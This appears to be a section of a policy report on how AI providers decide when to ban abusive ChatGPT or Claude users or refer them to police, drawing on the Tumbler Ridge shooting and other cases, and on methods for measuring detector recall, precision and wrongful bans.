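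### Waiting before a ban

OpenAI aims to revoke access as soon as it decides that someone has committed a bannable offense, but waiting can have advantages. An operator who loses an account within minutes may work out which request caused the ban, and investigators lose the chance to see which other accounts the operator uses. Stigler compared setting penalties to statistical sampling, in which observing someone for longer gives a better estimate of how likely they are to offend again.

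The risk is that the operator gets what they need in the meantime. Let *d* be the chance of that happening during the wait. If a ban would avert *h*<sub>now</sub> of harm today and *h*<sub>later</sub> after more investigation, waiting is worthwhile when:

$$(1-d)\,h_{\text{later}} > h_{\text{now}}$$

Banning a confirmed dangerous account on the invented service today averts $500,000 of harm on average. Suppose a week's investigation has a 30% chance of finding the operator's other accounts, and closing them all together would raise the chance of removing the AI's contribution from 25% to 60%. Banning after the week would then avert $710,000 on average, provided the operator had made no decisive progress in the meantime. Waiting is better only if the chance of such progress during the week is below about 30%.

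That condition might hold for the early stages of a weapons project that needs months of work, but it would be reckless to assume it for someone asking how many guards work at a particular building. The calculation also omits the provider's partial responsibility for what follows if it knowingly leaves a dangerous account open. If the investigation had only a 5% chance of finding more accounts, the limit on *d* would fall to about 7%, and an immediate ban would nearly always be better.

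Wilson and colleagues list collecting more evidence as a possible response to abuse, alongside blocking and banning. While a provider watches the account, it can lower the risk by refusing dangerous requests or answering them with a weaker model. But frequent refusals may alert the account's operator, and secretly weakening the model leaves a wrongly suspected user with bad answers and no visible decision to appeal. Investigators who choose to wait should therefore set a deadline in advance and decide which requests would end the wait at once.

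## Deciding when to tell the police or another authority

A referral to the police or another authority might stop an attack that a ban would not, because a banned user still has any gun or plan they had before. But a referral can also send armed officers to the home of someone who was never going to hurt anybody.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in British Columbia spent several days describing scenes of gun violence. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes *Wall Street Journal* reporting. OpenAI banned the account. A company spokeswoman said a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical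 harm to others, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

On February 10, 2026, the same person killed two family members at home, then an educational assistant and five students at a school in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge, before dying by suicide. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

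After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return had missed the attacker.

The letter also describes looser criteria for referrals. Several months earlier, OpenAI had begun consulting experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. It now accepts that someone may be about to attack without having told ChatGPT the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account from June 2025 if the company discovered it today. But OpenAI's statement of April 2026 still requires a risk to be "imminent and credible", so the kind of risk it looks for has stayed much the same even though it has changed the evidence it will accept.

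### What detection missed and what the threshold excluded

A classifier flagged the first account, and people read the conversations and found a violation serious enough for a ban. The case did not meet the threshold for referral, so a more accurate classifier would have made no difference.

Detection failed to link the second account to the same person as the first. O'Leary doesn't say what the attacker used it for, so it is unclear whether finding it would have given reviewers stronger evidence. Even so, someone who returns after a ban for violent content warrants another review.

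OpenAI may also have had a chance to catch the case between the two. If the looser criteria took effect before February, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence. A provider that changes its threshold can do this with fairly little work, because it has already found and reviewed the accounts.

The requirement that a risk be imminent fits this case badly. The attack came eight months after the ban, so reviewers could have believed the threat and still decided it wasn't imminent. Imminence is a reason to act fast, but the police have more time to prevent a planned attack when it is still months away.

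Nobody knows whether a referral would have stopped the attack. The police had already made welfare checks on the attacker and temporarily seized weapons, according to Particle News' *Report OpenAI declined to alert police after ChatGPT flagged suspects violent plans*. They might have done more after seeing the conversations, or they might have treated the referral as one more report about a person they already knew.

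### Judging a rule by one outcome

The deaths alone do not show that OpenAI's threshold was too high. This is the only account of its kind that became famous, but the reviewers in June 2025 were choosing what to do about every account that looked like it.

Suppose reviewers on the invented service see 500 accounts a year that describe violence in detail but name no target or date. If two belong to future attackers, referring all 500 accounts would be correct in only two cases. If 50 do, it would be correct in one case in ten. A single attack identifies one of these attackers but doesn't show how many others there are.

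The cost-based rule shows which of these figures would justify a referral. In the expected-harm example, an attack had a 5% chance of doing $100 million of harm, or $5 million on average, and a ban averted $500,000 of that. This leaves $4.5 million. If the police would prevent 40% of it, a referral averts another $1.8 million. Suppose that referring a harmless person does $20,000 of damage on average, counting officers' time, distress and the occasional wrongful arrest. The threshold is then:

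$$p > \frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 1{,}800{,}000} \approx 1.1\%$$

The provider should refer the group if 50 of the 500 are dangerous, but not if only two are. If the police could prevent only 4% of the remaining harm, because they had little to act on, the threshold would rise to 10%. These figures are invented. At a threshold of 1.1%, the police could visit about 90 harmless people for each dangerous one, which many people would reject even if the calculation favored it.

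The disagreement among OpenAI's staff is better evidence against the decision than the attack is, because several employees reportedly wanted to call the police before anyone knew what would happen. That evidence would be even stronger if those employees had rarely asked for referrals in other cases.

Outsiders can't easily form their own view. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In October, OpenAI went to court to challenge a demand for documents from the province's privacy commissioner, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

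### From 30 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

OpenAI used to refer 15 to 30 cases a year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarizes. The company says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would make at least 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before.

The lower threshold probably explains much of the increase, but ChatGPT's user base and OpenAI's detectors have also changed. The two figures come from different sources and may not count the same things. Rijo points out that OpenAI didn't say how many users or conversations were behind the new figure, which countries were involved, or how many arrests and charges there were. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, 200 referrals would be about one user in a million or fewer. That could be far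 too few or far too many, depending on how many of the 200 were dangerous.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to news reports about two cases, one in Brazil and one in Florida. The company picked these two from more than 200, so they can show that some referrals are useful, but not what share are.

### Four cases that reached the police

The Brazilian case is less clear than OpenAI's use of it suggests. Over about two months, a 36-year-old farmer told ChatGPT that he had offered someone money to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and that he enjoyed seeing people suffer. OpenAI told the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities. Diniz (2026) reports in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* that the state police received the case on June 16 and arrested the man three days later, a day before they believed he planned to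 act.

The police say their search confirmed everything OpenAI had told them. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026). The man denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. After 54 days a court released him because the investigation had taken too long, but ordered him to wear an electronic tag and stay away from the boy. In September prosecutors had still not charged him.

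The rope fits the messages about suicide, but the rope and bottles don't prove a plan to kill the child unless tests show that the bottles held poison. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a disturbed but harmless man in jail for almost eight weeks. A count of referrals or arrests would not distinguish between these outcomes.

Evidence from outside the chat made the Florida case much stronger. A former financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her with a gun outside her gym. Detectives compared the chat logs with text messages he had sent her, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). He pleaded guilty to three charges. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that he was sentenced to eight years' probation, including two years of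 electronic monitoring.

In Strasbourg, an elite police unit arrested a man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg* reports that the alert came from the FBI. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing beyond asking a chatbot questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalized against his will after his release from custody. The alert may have led to treatment he needed, though only after a frightening raid.

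Anthropic makes referrals too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

These four cases can't provide a success rate, because journalists hear about arrests but rarely about an officer who visits someone, talks briefly and leaves.

### The case for a lower threshold

Some of OpenAI's own staff pushed to alert the authorities more often than the company did. Families and survivors make the same case in court. Seven families sued for negligence in April, alleging that OpenAI stayed silent to protect its reputation and its plans to sell shares, according to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026). A news article on the website of Edelson, a law firm, reports 30 more suits, in which the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have called the police when it closed the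 account.

Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) covers a lawsuit filed in September. The province alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, and no court has ruled on the claim.

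The best argument on this side is that the police may have evidence the provider lacks. A provider sees violent writing but usually doesn't know whether the writer owns a gun, has threatened a neighbor or has a criminal record. If a criminal record is 50 times as common among dangerous users as among harmless ones who write similar things, finding one would raise a 1% chance of danger to about 34%. A provider that waits until its own evidence is conclusive will therefore withhold cases that the police could have recognized as dangerous.

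### The case against it

OpenAI's lawyers argued for protecting users' privacy, according to Inshorts. A lower threshold for referring users to the authorities also affects the privacy of users who are never referred, because staff read more private conversations to decide whom to refer.

Huxiu raises the worry that people will censor themselves if they think a chatbot might report them, and that those who most need help will hide the danger they pose. Suppose a provider refers half of the dangerous users it sees under a strict rule and 80% under a looser one. The looser rule leads to fewer referrals of dangerous users if it makes more than 37.5% of them stop writing anything revealing, since 80% of the remaining 62.5% is half. A chatbot also can't calm someone down or suggest a helpline if that person no longer confides in it.

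Some evidence from psychotherapy suggests that a duty to report can backfire. In 1976 California's supreme court ruled in the *Tarasoff* case that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, and many states adopted similar rules. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duty-to-warn laws had raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The estimated effect is surprisingly large given how few killers are in therapy, and other differences between the states may explain part of it.

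A provider has milder options than calling the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house, and a worried parent is less frightening than a police raid. But alerting parents doesn't help with adults who live alone, and it could be dangerous if the teenager fears the parent.

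### What the law requires

US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material but imposes no general duty to report a user's threats of violence. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider give the authorities a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. This helps explain why OpenAI asks whether a risk is imminent. If it reported vague threats that might lead to violence in a year, it would have a weaker claim to this emergency exception.

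Canada's federal privacy law also permits disclosure in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. The duty applies only to hosting services, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't clearly count as hosting.

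Court rulings could change both the Canadian and American systems. British Columbia is seeking damages and an order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. If the province or the families won, providers would have a strong financial reason to report more, even without new legislation. Meanwhile, OpenAI has promised the Canadian government that it will set up direct contacts with the police and keep working with officials on its criteria.

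### Bank reports and "crying wolf"

Banks have long had to report suspicious transactions, and their experience shows how penalizing a failure to report can go wrong. The economist Előd Takáts modeled the problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (*Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization*, 2011). In his model, a bank knows more than the government about which transactions look suspicious. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but almost nothing for an unnecessary report.

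In simplified form, if *k* is the cost of making a report, *F* the fine and *p* the probability that silence leads to a fine, the bank reports when:

$$pF > k \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{k}{F}$$

Raising the fine for failing to report lowers the threshold at which a bank reports a transaction. At first the government learns about more crimes, but beyond some point the bank reports so many harmless transactions that its reports no longer help the government choose what to investigate.

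A court could create the same incentive for the invented service by making it pay $10 million whenever someone it had flagged but not reported carried out an attack. A flagged account has a 0.45% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous user has a 5% chance of success, so each unreported flag would cost the service $2,250 on average. If a report cost $1,000, the cheapest policy would be to send all 19,890 flags a month to the police, who would then have to work out which ones matter.

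Suppose the police can investigate 100 referrals a month and choose which ones at random. The table compares three policies. In the last one, reviewers examine the 379 accounts left after the second automated check. They recognize 57 of the dangerous accounts, as in the earlier example, and wrongly suspect 43 harmless ones.

| What the service refers | Referrals | Dangerous accounts among them | Dangerous accounts the police investigate |
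|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every flag from the detector | 19,890 | 90 | 0.5 |
| Every account left after the second check | 379 | 81 | 21 |
| Only accounts that reviewers judge dangerous | 100 | 57 | 57 |

The police find more dangerous people through the service that refers the fewest of them than through any other. Referring everyone moves the shortage of reviewers to an agency that knows less about the accounts and also has to deal with burglaries and assaults.

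Takáts noted that American banks filed more reports after fines rose in the early 2000s, while money-laundering prosecutions fell. That fits the model, although prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, the police followed up on a median of 4% of reports at the banks that kept track. That figure understates the reports' value because investigators also search old reports when they open new cases. A searchable police archive of chatbot users' most disturbing conversations would be much harder to justify than an archive of bank reports.

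Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. American regulators took a milder approach in October 2025, when they told banks that they need not document every decision not to report, or conduct a separate review after each report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. Both changes make it less work to stay silent about a weak case, and so reduce the temptation to report it as a precaution.

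### Child-abuse reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's CyberTipline is a closer comparison because technology companies supply most of its reports. In April 2024 Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of it based on interviews with 66 people, including police officers and staff at technology companies. They found that officers had more reports than they could investigate and often couldn't tell which to pursue first. Two reports that each involve a single uploaded image can look identical, even when one leads to a person who shared a tasteless meme and the other to someone abusing a child. Estimates of the share of US reports that led to an arrest ranged from about 5% to 8%.

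Incomplete reports made the high volume of reports harder to handle. Some companies left out basic information about the user or didn't mark an image as a probable meme. Many also didn't say whether an employee had looked at the file. This matters because American police may need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has viewed, which can add days or weeks to a case.

A US law of May 2024 requires companies to keep the material they report for a year instead of 90 days, and to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children also let companies bundle related reports, such as thousands about one viral image. Reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents, so bundling accounts for more than half of the drop.

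Bundling doesn't help when reports contain nothing to investigate. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the center had received more than a million AI-related reports the previous year, most of them from Amazon, which had found abuse images in material it collected to train AI. Amazon didn't supply details of where the images came from, so the police could do little with the reports.

OpenAI and Anthropic together sent the center about 142,000 reports in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's referrals about violence are rare by comparison, and probably should be. A violent sentence is seldom a crime, so a person has to judge what it means, and reporting violent conversations automatically would be reckless. Automatic reporting is tolerable for known abuse images because they are usually illegal in themselves and software can match them almost without error.

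### What makes a referral usable

The police need to know who the person is and where to find them. A payment record or phone number may identify someone when the name on an account is false. If a provider has linked several accounts, it should tell the police how sure it is of each link, or officers may visit the wrong home.

Investigators also need the whole exchange. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages and left out ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo. Without the replies, an investigator can't tell whether the farmer raised the subject of poison himself, was answering a question, or was making up a story with ChatGPT. The full conversation can reveal more private information, but leaving out the replies could make a user seem more or less guilty to a judge than he is.

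In a referral, a provider should separate what it observed from what it concluded. An officer can check "The user named a school and asked about its opening hours on Friday", but "high risk of violence" is mostly the provider's opinion. The provider should also mention evidence against its conclusion, such as 30 earlier chapters of a crime novel, and state whether a person has read the conversation. If it sends several cases at once, it should rank them, because it has seen thousands of similar accounts and a small-town police force may never have seen one.

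How quickly a referral reaches the local police depends partly on its route. The Brazilian case passed from OpenAI to the FBI, then to the Ministry of Justice and the state police, who received it four days before the supposed date of the killing. One more slow handover could have made the referral useless. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised Canada should shorten the route there, if someone answers at night and can reach the right local force.

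After a referral, police will often have to ask the provider for more information. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of user accounts in the first half of 2026, an average of 73 a quarter, and 28 emergency requests. If even half of the 200 referrals in the next quarter led to a follow-up request, that would add 100 requests, more than the quarterly average for content requests. A provider that lowers its referral threshold therefore needs more staff both to write referrals and to answer the requests that follow.

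## Checking whether the system works

A provider can measure its detector's precision from staff reviews of flagged accounts, which record how many are dangerous. Recall is much harder to measure because its denominator includes the dangerous accounts that the detector missed, and nobody reviews those. If the detector catches 90 dangerous accounts, staff will find those 90 whether the service has 100 dangerous accounts or 1,000.

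Even precision can be misleading if staff don't review a random sample of flags. On the invented service, a team that read only the 1,000 highest-scoring flags out of 19,890 would find about 39 dangerous accounts and might report a precision of 3.9%, although precision across all the flags is 0.45%.

For common violations, a provider can calculate recall from prevalence, as Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. It divides the number of violations it acted on by the estimated total. If the invented service acts on 10,000 low-harm violators a month, and a random sample gives an estimated total of 173,000 to 227,000, its recall is between 4.4% and 5.8%. This doesn't work for dangerous accounts, because the service has no good estimate of how many there are.

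### Sampling below the threshold

Staff could instead review accounts that scored just too low for a flag. At the stricter threshold used earlier, the service flags 60 of its 100 dangerous accounts, and the next 18,340 accounts by score include 30 more. If staff spent three months reviewing a random 3,000 of those 18,340, they would expect to find about five dangerous accounts. From that, they would estimate about 30 in the whole group, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 70, and a recall of 60 out of 90, or 67%.

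The true recall is 60%, because another ten dangerous accounts are among the almost ten million that scored even lower. If a random sample of 10,000 of those lower-scoring accounts contained no dangerous ones, there could still be up to about 3,000 in the whole group, by the rule of three. On this evidence alone, recall could be anywhere from 2% to 67%.

Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, which divides items into bands by classifier score and samples the suspicious bands more heavily. If *T* is the number of correct flags, and staff review *n*<sub>k</sub> of the *N*<sub>k</sub> accounts in unflagged band *k* and find *m*<sub>k</sub> dangerous ones, then:

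$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{T}{T+\sum_k N_k\,\frac{m_k}{n_k}}$$

In simulations, Wei and colleagues found that this method greatly reduced the effort needed to estimate recall, and they then tried it on part of Reddit. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses importance sampling, a related method for rare categories that makes some items more likely to enter the sample and then weights the results to compensate.

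All these methods depend on the scores being informative. If a detector doesn't recognize some kind of misuse, accounts engaged in it will fall into the lowest band, where staff might review one in 1,000. Finding one dangerous account there would add 1,000 to the estimated number missed, and finding none would add nothing.

### Planted accounts and traced incidents

A provider can estimate recall without knowing how many dangerous users it has by planting test accounts. Its testers behave as dangerous users would, without telling the reviewers, and count how many of their accounts the system catches. If it catches 45 of 50, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The test covers every step from the first classifier to the ban and shows how long each takes.

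The result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers think of. Testers who study past cases will tend to imitate the people the provider already knows how to catch, so the estimate will probably be too high. It helps to use outside testers who haven't seen the detector's training data.

Outsiders can also run such tests uninvited. The Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content through OpenAI's form for EU users. Its page is titled *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*. This small test checked a reporting route rather than a detector, but if such a route doesn't work, a low number of confirmed user reports doesn't show that misuse is rare.

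Investigators can also start with attacks or arrests they learn about from other sources and trace them back through the logs. In the Tumbler Ridge case, this showed that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's first account and missed the second. Providers can search very large numbers of stored records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one such search, though it was for misbehavior by Anthropic's own models, not by users. Tracing fails when the provider didn't keep the conversations or can't tell which account the attacker used.

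Known incidents also overrepresent failures. If a provider stopped everyone it caught, every successful attack would come from an account it had missed, and recall estimated from those attacks would be zero. Cases that the police discovered through the provider's own referrals bias the estimate upward because the provider caught all of them, so investigators should leave them out.

### Overlap between two detection routes

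The overlap method described earlier for estimating prevalence also gives an estimate of recall. Suppose that classifiers find 60 dangerous accounts, outside tips find 20, and 12 are on both lists. The classifiers' estimated recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the estimated total is:

$$\text{total} = \frac{60 \times 20}{12} = 100$$

The two lists contain 68 different accounts, so about 32 others appear on neither. The estimate is rough because the lists are short. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small samples, gives (61 × 21 / 13) − 1, or about 98 accounts in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 69 to 126.

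That interval accounts for chance but not for the bias that arises when both routes find the same careless people. The method assumes that every member of the population is equally likely to be found, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. The next table shows how large the bias could be if half of the 100 are careless.

| | Careless | Careful | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
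| Dangerous accounts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by classifiers | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Found by tips | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Expected on both lists | 16.2 | 0.6 | 16.8 |

The lists are as long as before, but they now share about 17 accounts instead of 12. The estimated total falls to 60 × 20 / 16.8, or about 71, and the classifiers' recall appears to be 84% when it is really 60%. In general, if *a* and *b* are the chances that each route finds a particular account, and *N* is the true total, the estimate will be about:

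$$N \times \frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\bar a\,\bar b+\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)}$$

The bars mark averages across accounts. The covariance is positive when accounts that are easy for one route to find are also easy for the other, and a positive covariance pulls the estimate below *N*. The worst case is a group that neither route can ever find, because all three numbers, and therefore the estimate, stay the same whether that group has ten members or 1,000.

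Other errors make the estimate too high. If a quarter of the tips were about harmless accounts, those accounts would lengthen one list without adding to the overlap, and the estimate would be a third too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of links in computer-checked mathematics, derives the same relation for a simple case: the estimate is too high by a factor of one divided by the second list's precision. Reviewers can also miss an overlap if they don't notice that two accounts belong to one operator. They should therefore confirm the cases on both lists and link related accounts before anyone calculates the estimate.

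*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested a method that uses several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents took, in cases where the true number was known. The 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time when each log lost records independently, but only 19% of the time when losses were a fifth higher for actions that one of the logs couldn't record. The intervals were barely wider in the second case, so an analyst would have had no warning that they were unreliable.

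The kind of evidence made an even larger difference. In a live test, Theodoro combined logs of the agents' activity with a record of the changes they left behind, and the interval was right in 269 of 277 usable runs. With the activity logs alone, it was right in ten. For the same reason, two classifiers that read the same conversations would probably work poorly as a pair. Tips from victims or the police are a better second source because they often start with something that happened outside the chat.

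Since each method has a different bias, a provider learns more by using several. Overlap and sampling just below the threshold both tend to overstate recall, while traced incidents tend to understate it. If sampling gave 67%, overlap 84% and traced incidents 40%, the true figure would probably be between 40% and 67%, and the provider should report that range.

### Appeals and wrongful bans

Recall concerns the dangerous people a provider fails to catch. The most visible evidence about the harmless people it punishes comes from appeals. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and Anthropic's July edition give these totals, from which the last two rows follow:

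| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Both rates roughly tripled. Greater willingness to appeal doesn't explain this, because there were 3.6 appeals for every 100 bans in the first period and 3.5 in the second. Anthropic may have made mistakes more often, become better at correcting them, or started forgiving people who had broken a rule. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

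Neither rate measures the share of bans that were wrong. The first covers only people who appealed. They may be more likely than other banned users to be innocent, but many guilty users may also appeal because they have little to lose. The second rate counts every ban without a successful appeal as correct, although some innocent people will have given up or opened another account. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans in the first half of 2026 would have been wrong, not 42,000.

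Overturn rates also depend on how a company handles complaints. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts complaints to very large platforms in the EU in the second half of 2025. Among complaints with a disclosed outcome, the platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of their decisions. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN, a gap that seems too wide for error rates alone to explain. YouTube also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints, which could discourage people with valid complaints too.

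In the same period, independent dispute bodies decided 7,770 cases brought by people who persisted, and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. These cases were probably stronger than average, but the result is a reason not to assume that a ban was right just because the company rejected the appeal.

Re-reviewing a random sample of bans would measure wrongful bans directly. Experts would examine 1,000 bans, including ones nobody had appealed, without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. If they found 20 mistakes, the estimated rate would be 2%, with an interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. Among 11.4 million bans, that would mean roughly 140,000 to 350,000 mistakes, a much narrower range than the appeals give.

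The provider should draw a separate sample for each level of severity. Otherwise, bans for minor violations could fill the sample and hide a high error rate among bans for planning violence. The provider should also re-review some cases that staff dismissed, to see how often staff clear dangerous people. The experts, like second readers, should if possible have different training from the first reviewers or access to more evidence.

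### What AI companies disclose in Europe

European rules now require much of this information. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out templates for reports under the Digital Services Act. Companies must report the accuracy, precision and recall of each type of automated moderation system. Online platforms must also report how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and the median time they took to decide a complaint.

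When AI companies explain their enforcement in writing, they say little about errors. In its report for 2024, OpenAI says that an automated system counts violations toward closing an account, and that trained staff typically judge each violation. Software could remove custom versions of ChatGPT from OpenAI's store automatically. Staff handle appeals against closures.

The section of that report on accuracy and "possible rate of error" gives no error rate. Instead, it reports that a new moderation model scored 42% higher on an internal test, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. That could be a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 or from 0.60 to 0.85. The score also depends on what share of the test cases were harmful, and it doesn't show how many users the system wrongly flagged.

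For 2025, OpenAI published its figures in a separate spreadsheet with a cover letter. In the letter, OpenAI says that human oversight supplements automated tools and that users can challenge some decisions through an internal complaints process. It also explains that the median time for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians. A subcategory with three reports therefore counts as much as one with 30,000, and the published time may be far from what a typical user experienced.

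Anthropic likewise published an overview alongside its spreadsheet. The overview gives no error rates and says the required format is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai".

OpenAI will soon have to disclose more. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and the service must meet the stricter rules by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). These rules include reports every six months and accuracy figures for each official EU language. Anthropic calculated that its EU user numbers for the six months to October 2025 were well below the 45 million threshold for these duties, so it has to report only once a year.

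More disclosure won't necessarily bring clarity. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports from eight social networks to use the new templates. These are some of the figures the companies gave for their own automated systems:

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
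| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, although its systems missed nearly half of the violations. YouTube's figures, taken literally, mean that its systems caught 15 of every 10,000 violations in users' content but nearly all of those in advertisements. The companies may be using different definitions of recall. Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that the law allowed several definitions, and the later templates still let each company choose its own method as long as the company describes it. A regulator that wants to compare AI providers would need to specify the sample, the base rate and who decides what counts as a violation.

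### Figures that mislead

Ban counts are the easiest figure to improve without preventing any harm. In a month of 1,000 reviews, the invented service's staff can find 39 dangerous accounts in the stricter queue. If they used those reviews to look for low-harm violators instead, they could ban nearly 1,000 accounts, and a manager who judged them by bans would think they were 25 times as productive.

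Reviewers' decisions can mislead in another way when the provider uses them to train and test its detector. Suppose the detector flags 90 of 100 dangerous accounts, and staff review every flagged account but recognize only 63 of those 90 as dangerous. The records then show 63 dangerous accounts, all flagged, so the detector's recall appears to be 100% rather than 90%. The 27 accounts that staff wrongly cleared enter the training data as examples of harmless behavior, which trains the next version of the detector to ignore similar accounts. Drift in reviewers' judgments would affect the detector in the same way.

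To prevent this, a team can keep a test set that experts have carefully labeled and nobody uses for training. It should include cases from tips, traced incidents and samples of unflagged accounts, and record each case's source.

Test sets with too many dangerous cases, like the balanced ones discussed earlier, can make precision look far too high. If half the accounts in a test were dangerous, the invented detector's precision would be 99.8% instead of 0.45%. Such a set is still useful for measuring recall.

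Even a good measurement goes out of date. A new AI model may write longer answers or handle new kinds of work, and a new group of customers may discuss subjects that the detector scores as suspicious. If such a change raised the share of compliant accounts that score above the stricter threshold from 0.005% to 0.02%, the queue would grow from 1,550 accounts to about 3,020. Staff reviewing 1,000 at random would find 20 dangerous accounts instead of 39, although the detector, the threshold and the number of dangerous users hadn't changed.

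The provider should therefore repeat its tests whenever it releases a model, and watch for sudden changes in the number and type of flags. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes checking a classifier on a new batch of cases at regular intervals, using a sampling method that needs few human labels. This would work for frequent violations, but a new batch would contain too few dangerous accounts, so planted accounts are a better way to notice a drop in recall for them.

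### A short set of figures to report

A provider could describe its performance with five figures, reported separately for each level of severity. The best way to measure them depends on severity, because staff can examine nearly every confirmed grave violation but only a sample of confirmed minor ones.

| Figure | Grave harm | Minor violations |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | All reviewed flags, plus a random sample of unread ones | Random sample of flags |
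| Recall, as a range | Planted accounts, traced incidents and overlap | Random or stratified sample of accounts |
| Share detected within a day, a week and a month | Planted accounts and traced incidents | Sampled violators |
| Share of bans that were wrong | Re-review of every ban | Re-review of a random sample |
| Flags awaiting review | Number, and age of the oldest | Number |

Each figure needs a sample size and a margin of error, and the report should state how many accounts were active. "Two of three planted accounts" is much weaker evidence than "67%" suggests. The report should list referrals to the police separately and, where the police supply the information, state how many led to a confirmed threat.

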